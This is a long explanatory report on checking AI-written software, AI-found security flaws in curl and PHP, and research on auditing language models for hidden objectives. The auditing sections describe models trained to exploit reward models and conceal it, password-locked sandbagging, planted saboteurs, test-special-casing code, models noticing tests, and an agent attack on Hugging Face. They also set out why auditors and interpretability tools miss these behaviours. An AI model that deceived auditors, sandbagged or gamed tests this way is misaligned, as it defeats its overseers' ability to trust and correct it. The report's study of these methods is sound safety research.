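Translation validation is probably the best model for checking agents, because it doesn't require trusting the translator. Anthropic and Theorem did something similar by checking each proof without trusting Claude. With agents, there is no original program to compare the output against, so somebody has to supply a specification instead.

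### The objection from 1979

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known case against formal verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used the theorem in their own work. This process tends to expose errors. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to give them this attention, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years.

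Automatic checking is a good answer to this part of the argument. A kernel checks step 600,000 as rigorously as the first. Proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem show how much mathematics has changed. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995 took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean, too many for any group of colleagues to discuss.

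The three critics had a second argument, which still applies when proofs are checked automatically. Turning people's informal needs into a formal specification is necessarily an informal step, so no proof can cover it. They imagined a programmer whose computer prints "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the program matches its specification, but not whether it is safe or dependable, or what happens outside the conditions that the specification assumes.

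Keles thinks specifications used to get the kind of social scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues valued. Proofs like those for seL4 and CompCert took so long that researchers staked their reputations on them. Other experts reviewed the work, built on it, and still found bugs later. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and few experts are available to check what all those proofs establish. The concern is sound, because if agents also write the specifications, people could fall behind on reading those just as they have with code. Keles suggests that developers stop calling software "verified" and name the exact properties they have proved.

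Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives a reason why engineers have nevertheless become enthusiastic about formal verification. They don't fully understand the programs that agents write, so they need some other reason to believe that the programs work. A proof can give them that reason without restoring their understanding. For example, an engineer with a proof that totals never fall below zero may still not know where to add a new kind of discount.

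### What to read in a proof of VP ≠ VNP

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with versions in Lean. The proofs settled a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the 1970s.

The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the better-known determinant is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of an n-by-n grid can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The AI systems proved that no method based on these operations can compute the permanent within any such limit.

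A reader who wants to rely on the Lean version can skip the proof but must read the final statement and every definition it uses. If the definition of a permitted calculation had accidentally left out subtraction and negative numbers, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a far easier theorem, which Jerrum and Snir proved in 1982. Such mistakes are less likely with Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement involves little more than whole numbers and powers.

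The reader also relies on the software that translates ordinary Lean into the simpler language of the kernel. The Ethereum Foundation, which uses Lean to verify software for its blockchain, warns that a bug in this software could lead the kernel to check a valid proof of the wrong statement. Keles reports that people now routinely validate new proofs with a tool called comparator. This addresses many technical risks, but a person still has to decide whether the definitions match what mathematicians mean by VP and VNP.

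### Properties that resist specification

Mathematicians had agreed on those definitions long before the proof. For most software, nobody has written down everything it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break an implicit rule about how a program should work. The agent's gift-card edit broke the rule that customers keep their unspent money, but it doesn't make the program crash or read the wrong memory, so it would pass every check in the library project.

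Such a rule is often easy to specify once somebody notices it. The engineer could require that the balance after an order equals the balance before it minus the amount the customer spent from the card. It is harder to think of the rule before the fault appears. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A person may still have to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or what the shop intended.

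Other properties are hard to define even after someone has thought of them. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can state precisely what an engine must do, and the same is true of a database. A good seat has no formula because it depends on taste and on who is sitting in it, and user interfaces are similar. A developer could prove that every button on a screen responds within a second, but not that a worried patient will find the right one.

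For these properties, people have to judge examples, either by trying the program themselves or through scenario tests like StrongDM's. Formal proof could save a team from having to look for memory errors, leaving more time for the questions that only its users can answer.

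## Security flaws reported faster than they can be fixed

Few programs come with proofs like those for the 123 libraries, so people still have to find most security flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. AI models have made finding them much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which Delinea later joined, to search for such flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of 629 that the projects had fixed.

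### From discovery to installation

A flaw in curl, open-source software for transferring data, shows how much has to happen between finding a vulnerability and protecting users. Apple includes curl in macOS, and thousands of Windows applications contain a copy. Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, a collection of posts by curl's lead developer, explains that if a server broke off an upload in a certain way, curl released the memory holding its record of the transfer but kept a pointer to it. curl could then store data from the server in the same place and treat part of that data as the address of code to run. A malicious server might therefore have run its own code on the user's computer.

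Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with the company's OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September, with a demonstration that curl's developers could run. They confirmed the flaw within hours. During triage, they rated it "high" instead of "critical" because a successful attack needed an upload of about the right size, a particular arrangement of memory and several other conditions, and a crash was more likely. They then prepared a patch and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, and also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities.

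Users were exposed until they installed the new version, and curl's developers cannot install it for them. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, recalls a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's library on its Windows computers and asked for help updating it. Only whoever built that copy could replace it without risking crashing the application that used it.

| Step | Who does it | Effect of AI so far |
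|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Security researchers and companies | Much faster |
| Reproduction | The reporter, then the developers | Much faster, because models often supply a working demonstration |
| Triage | The developers or a security firm | Little faster, because models often misjudge severity |
| Patch | The developers, sometimes with the reporter | Somewhat faster, but people often have to correct or rewrite the patch |
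| Release | The developers | No clear change |
| Installation | Whoever runs or bundles the software | No clear change |

If the people who triage security flaws are already at their limit, finding flaws faster lengthens their queue without getting the flaws fixed sooner. Coding agents had much the same effect on reviewers' queues.

### What Anthropic's ledger counts

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding. According to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce a finding, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent of them. Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this check, bringing the total to 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects.

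Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In early October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, the totals had grown by almost 9,000 candidates but only about 400 reviews.

Until a disclosure period ends, each ledger entry shows a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, in place of the details. Anyone can later check the full report against the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered it. Withholding the details hides unfixed flaws from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging most of the findings. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the lack of detail "a big problem".

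The harshest review came from the security company VulnCheck. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without yet being marked as fixed. The share fixed depends heavily on which counts go into it:

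| Calculation | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed, out of all candidates (217 / 37,966) | 0.6% |
| Marked fixed, out of those reported to maintainers (217 / 5,083) | 4.3% |
| Patched according to the dashboard, out of those reported (629 / 5,087) | 12.4% |

The lowest figure is a poor measure of repair, because maintainers had never seen most of the candidates. The other two differ because the ledger lags behind the fixes. In May, the dashboard listed 97 flaws as patched, according to a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), but VulnCheck found in June that the ledger still listed only 27. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and withholds details until the disclosure period ends. Garrity's own count of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic was 442, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

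Repair would look slower than it is even if the ledger were up to date, because many of the reports are recent. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. If maintainers had fixed all of those and none of the later ones, the share fixed in November would have been 31 per cent (1,596 / 5,087).

Slow repair is still a large part of the explanation. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of the flaws reported by then would still have been open more than five months later. These bounds are rough because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

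The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so the rise means that Anthropic counted some flaws twice. Garrity takes it as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first, but the definition doesn't support that reading.

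Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment by publication, but its dashboard describes patches as a "lagging indicator". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the company's sharp tone.

### Better reports, and more of them

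curl had offered rewards for vulnerability reports since 2019, and chatbots made it easy to submit convincing but false ones. In January 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, announced that the rewards would stop at the end of the month, in an attempt to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

Reports have since become much better. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Ending the rewards may have discouraged some bad reports, but Stenberg told a Swedish magazine (*New problem*, etn.se) that the main reason was better tools, since many other projects had seen the same change.

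Good security reports take more work than bad ones because developers cannot simply dismiss them. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team of seven received three or four reports a week, each of which could take several people hours or days to assess. By May 2026, the team was receiving more than one a day, according to a post quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026).

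In late October, curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, which sends projects AI-generated reports that no person has checked. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 45 reports arrived in one email on 5 November, about three months' worth at the 2025 rate. The scanner had rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. The developers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

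Ninety-one per cent of the reports identified a real fault, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. Garrity used an early, partial count from curl to question Anthropic's 94.2 per cent accuracy, but the two rates measure different things because Anthropic's includes real flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Results look better for more serious findings. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates.

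curl's developers still had to investigate all 45 reports to find the five that mattered, and 11 of the bugs remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them 13 days later.

### Ranking flaws by likely exploitation

The same pressure affects software far beyond curl. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the year's total of recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

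Attackers exploit few flaws, so the order in which a company fixes them matters a great deal. Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and time to fix 100, and attackers will exploit 14 of the 1,000, or 1.4 per cent. Fixing 100 at random would catch 1.4 of the 14 on average. A ranking that places half of the dangerous flaws in its top 100 would catch seven. Because the share exploited has stayed stable while the total number of flaws has doubled, a company can keep treating roughly the same fraction as urgent, but it will have twice as many urgent flaws.

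Such a ranking is based on attacks that somebody has noticed, so it may miss flaws that spies exploit quietly. It also relies on attackers continuing to choose similar targets. If AI makes difficult attacks easier, attackers may start using flaws that were once too much trouble, or combine several minor ones. And a flaw that attackers are unlikely to use may still deserve an early fix if exploiting it could shut down a hospital.

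Garrity found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent, and concluded that the findings were of little use to attackers. That may be right, but the rate could also be low because many of the flaws are recent, or because Glasswing is achieving its purpose of getting flaws fixed before attackers find them.

### Emergency repairs to PHP

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

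Publishing a fix lets attackers compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and AI can help them. To protect an affected website, its operator has to install the update before attackers exploit the flaw. If a tenth of the remaining vulnerable sites updated each day, 59 per cent of the original number would still be vulnerable after five days (0.9⁵).

Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, which gave attackers a head start. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Limiting access probably helped some sites, since an operator can do it quickly while testing an update.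 But it also keeps out legitimate visitors, so it can only be a temporary measure.

### Patches, money and limits

A report that includes a good patch saves maintainers much of the repair work. The security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) praises the skilled people who checked the findings and notes that Aisle's staff contributed several dozen code changes. KIberblick runs a smaller project that checks every finding before reporting it, and says developers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. That is far above Anthropic's 12.4 per cent, though a small project can choose responsive maintainers and follow up on each report.

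AI-written patches need careful testing. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. Few patches met their standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The six flaws were unusually complex, and newer models may do better. Stenberg found some of OSS Scanner's patches almost exactly right, but more often people had to write the fix themselves.

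Money can increase the capacity for repair. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Volunteer projects cannot add staff this way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new $35 million fund that pays in Claude credits. Credits can help maintainers draft patches or sort reports, but they cannot pay wages, and maintainers' time is the scarcest resource. Companies that depend on curl have not filled the gap. Curl's developers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July but kept supporting paying customers, and nobody bought a new support contract.

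Limiting submissions gives maintainers immediate relief. Some asked Anthropic to slow its submissions, according to a company update quoted by longform.social. Stenberg (2026) later announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from 26 October people should report curl's low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that volunteers can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, so curl still keeps reports of more serious flaws private.

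Limiting reports does not remove the flaws, and if one company stops looking, another may find them. Stenberg called the July break possibly the best decision the curl project had made in a long while, and as of early August he knew of no harm from it. But if Tong had found the upload flaw on 1 July, nobody at curl would have looked at the report for a month.

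## Searching a model's internals for a hidden objective

Maintainers fix security flaws one at a time, but many faults in AI-written software may have a common cause in the model that wrote it. Suppose the shop's agent replaced negative totals with zero because training had rewarded the shortest edit that passes the tests. The same tendency could affect every change it makes, for every customer. Someone who found the tendency by examining the model would learn something about all those changes without reading any of them.

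Searching a model's internals could save a lot of work. If a team spends 240 hours examining a model that goes on to write 100,000 changes, the examination takes under nine seconds per change, while reading a 40-line change at 200 lines an hour takes 12 minutes. But examining the model can only reveal its tendencies. A model with no bad tendencies can still misread a request, so somebody has to check the changes too.

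The result also applies only to the version the team examined, and companies replace their models quickly. Google released a new model in its faster, cheaper Flash line about every 26 days, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, described Google's pace as still accelerating. A new version may keep most of the old one's behavior, but an auditor can't assume that it does.

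### A model trained to please its scorer

Researchers run auditing games to test whether people can detect a model's hidden habit. These games apply fault seeding to whole models. One group trains a model to have a known flaw, and another investigates it without knowing what the flaw is. In the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, which are programs that replace human judges in scoring a language model's answers during training. Exploiting a reward model's errors to score well is a form of reward hacking.

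*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The invented paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

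The researchers left the other five preferences out of training to find out what the model had learned. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on these five. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did act on them. For example, it often followed a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. It had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it had read that reward models score highly.

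Four teams of people investigated the model, and three discovered its hidden objective. Researchers could look for the objective by having the model write something other than its usual answers. Clues about the reward models' preferences appeared in 1.2 per cent of samples when the model wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent when it continued a text about "the assistant". Even the lower rate is useful, because 200 samples would include at least one clue about 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.988²⁰⁰).

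These methods worked only because the model's training to hide its objective had gaps. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and trained it to resist questioning. After that training, the two methods almost never revealed anything.

The training data was a more direct source, because anyone searching it could find the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the success of earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to that data, which outside auditors may not have.

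### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Auditors can also examine what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

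activation ≈ s₁ × feature₁ + s₂ × feature₂ + …

Each s is the strength of one feature, and most strengths are zero. Training adjusts the features and strengths to make this total as small as possible:

reconstruction error + λ × (s₁ + s₂ + …)

The reconstruction error is the difference between the sum and the real activation. The second term penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

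Take an activation with only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and an autoencoder with three features:

- "payments", (1, 0)
- "testing", (0, 1)
- "code written to fool a test", (0.6, 0.8)

The autoencoder could reproduce the activation exactly as 1.2 × payments + 1.6 × testing, with a total strength of 2.8. It could also use 2 × "code written to fool a test", with a total strength of 2, which gives it a smaller penalty.

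The feature activations don't prove that the model is cheating. People or AI models label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and the same feature might be just as active when the model rejects somebody else's cheating code. The activations would also fit equally well if the model had been processing payments and testing separately. Even a correctly labeled feature might have no effect on the code. To test that, a researcher has to suppress the feature and see whether the output changes.

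The Llama replication contains a real example of a misleading feature. Sheshadri and colleagues found one that was active when their model used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which the invented paper had listed as behaviors reward models score highly. The feature therefore looked like a sign of the hidden objective. In the original Llama model, however, it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who did not already know the objective might have dismissed it.

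A sparse autoencoder can also miss a concept that is rare in its own training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed with one trained on text without them. The first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

### Tracing one computation

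A list of active features does not explain how a model arrived at its answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried to explain this using circuit tracing. They built a more readable substitute, with 30 million features, for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to graph how features influenced one another on a particular prompt. They then removed the less important connections, grouped related features by hand and tested the result on the original model.

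For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model had gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

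The same method gave a detailed picture of the model from the auditing game. One feature represented the reward-model preferences described in the Oxford paper. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the chance that the model would add the extra verse after a poem from about 48 to 12 per cent.

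The hidden objective did not fully explain the model's behaviour, however. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", mainly through pathways that did not involve the reward-model features. Training had apparently also given it a simple habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. An auditor who removed the objective might therefore leave some of the bad behaviour in place.

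Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt took three hours, each useful explanation would take about 12 hours.

Each graph explains a single step in the output, usually one word or part of a word. A 40-line code change might contain 400 such steps, so tracing each one would take 1,200 hours in total, or 6,000 times as long as reading the code. In practice, an auditor would trace only a few suspicious steps, but would first need some other way to find them.

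Researchers have since tried to automate parts of this work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes software that groups related features by testing how they respond to different prompts. The published results cover two versions of the state-capital example, too few to show how well the software would work on code.

### Translating activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe a model's activations in ordinary language instead of using graphs and feature labels. They use two modified copies of the model under examination. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. In the finished versions, the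 reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

An auditor can read such a description in seconds, but it may be wrong. For a couplet about a rabbit, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but had no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

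The researchers could still test some descriptions by experiment. In the rabbit couplet, the descriptions indicated that the model had chosen its rhyme before writing the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one description and made matching edits throughout. They then converted the edited description back into an activation and used the difference to alter the model. The rhyme changed about half the time, which supports the description but suggests that it was incomplete.

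The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it impractical for reading every part of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

### Agents that conduct the audit

Expert auditors are scarce, and they cannot play the same auditing game twice because they know the answer after the first time. AI agents can start afresh each time, and many can work at once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that questioned the model from Marks and colleagues' game, searched its training data and examined its features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of single runs. Agents often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their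 findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent.

Ten independent runs with a 13 per cent success rate would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but that helps only if somebody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Bricken and colleagues developed and tested their agent on this one game, so its results may overstate how well it would do on other models.

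In the May 2026 rerun, the agents had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no access to the training data. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The similarity to the 13 per cent from 2025 is a coincidence, because the agents, tools and access were all different. The rerun shows that auditors can sometimes find an objective without seeing the data that produced it, though they usually fail.

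A single game cannot show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Help given to the agent | Needs access to the model's internals | Success rate |
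|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, generated by another AI | No | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue as its own answer | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make answers more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

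None of the three best methods examined a model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although they were useful in particular cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two methods that did not examine internals.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles cheating by coding agents. When a model with this behaviour faced an impossible programming problem, it wrote code that returned the expected test answers and presented this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of following up on this useful clue, and missed the cheating. Better tools therefore won't help much unless the auditor, whether a person or an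 AI, can use the clues they provide.

*Petri* describes an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test a model in many invented situations. Its developers tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, which is far more than a person could test by hand in the same time, but it can miss behaviour that none of the instructions would provoke. The tool can also distract an auditor. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model they were auditing only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read the summaries spent their questions on ideas that came from Petri.

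### Two hundred and forty hours with five models

Experts can struggle even with more time and better tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, training some to give worse answers unless the prompt contained a password. Another team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

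In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could retrain the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

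The time limits work out at 48 hours per model. At that rate, four people could examine all four of Google's autumn releases in little more than a week. The pace of releases would therefore have been less of an obstacle than the investigators' verdicts, which were too unreliable to be useful.

Retraining on a single correct worked example of a test question restored every sandbagging model's full performance. But it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. A company that only wants an accurate measure of what its model can do may not need to know why the model improved.

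The auditor did much better in an easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. Two harmless models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would clear both a quarter of the time.

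### Planted and natural behaviour

Researchers usually have to plant a behaviour in a model to know whether an auditor's answer is right, and planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn in *AuditBench* that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas behaviour from ordinary training may be spread more widely.

Their results also depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned it from examples and then received stronger training against confessing. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

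Habits that a model picks up by accident are sometimes no harder to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues' models were difficult because people had trained them to defeat investigators. A coding agent that accidentally learns to special-case tests may not try to hide it.

Anthropic's researchers have used natural language autoencoders on at least one problem that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had mistaken small cues for signs that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. This was a useful success, but the method helped explain a problem that was already visible, which is easier than discovering a hidden one.

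Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that most methods for detecting unusual behaviour require knowing which behaviour to look for, and usually require labelled examples of it. The paper proposes comparing a suspect model's activations with those of a clean version, which auditors would need to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead describes retraining a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviours without the researchers needing to know what triggered them. Nobody has yet established how this method compares with other auditing methods.

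### Checking the explanations and the auditors

Asking the model would be much simpler, but its explanations can be false. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Circuit tracing indicated that it had instead estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another.

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced introspection adapters, small additions that train a model to report behaviours it has learned. One adapter can work on models with very different later training, so auditors might not have to start again with every release. However, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found in preliminary tests that misleading or even neutral opening words could make an adapted model give false reports almost every time. Auditors therefore still need to confirm what an adapted model reports.

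Automated auditors can also be wrong. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark could not measure how often an agent would falsely accuse a model without one. It also used an AI model to decide whether a guess was right. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked an AI grader that they used for a different task, two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it on 97 per cent. Even so, Claude models may share blind spots with the Claude models they audit.

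A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers using natural language autoencoders found signs that Claude thought it was being tested in 26 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations with real users. These percentages are useful for comparison, but they do not measure how certain the model was.

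Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to make coding audits more realistic by supplying Petri with instructions, tools and codebases from real use. The average score on their measure of how well audits pass for real work rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits. However, even the improved audits were usually distinguishable from real work.

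## Outside auditors at AI laboratories

An auditor who can read the records of a model's everyday work inside a company has less need to make tests look realistic. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it only internally. Testing a model also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs, or how staff respond to alerts.

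In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, continuing "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has so far come closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

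### What the evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators, who include staff from the consultancy Accenture, get less access and have narrower rights to publish.

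A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of their terms.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Its own risk assessments, with redactions that Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
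| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its own findings, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | Its own report, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal computations | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

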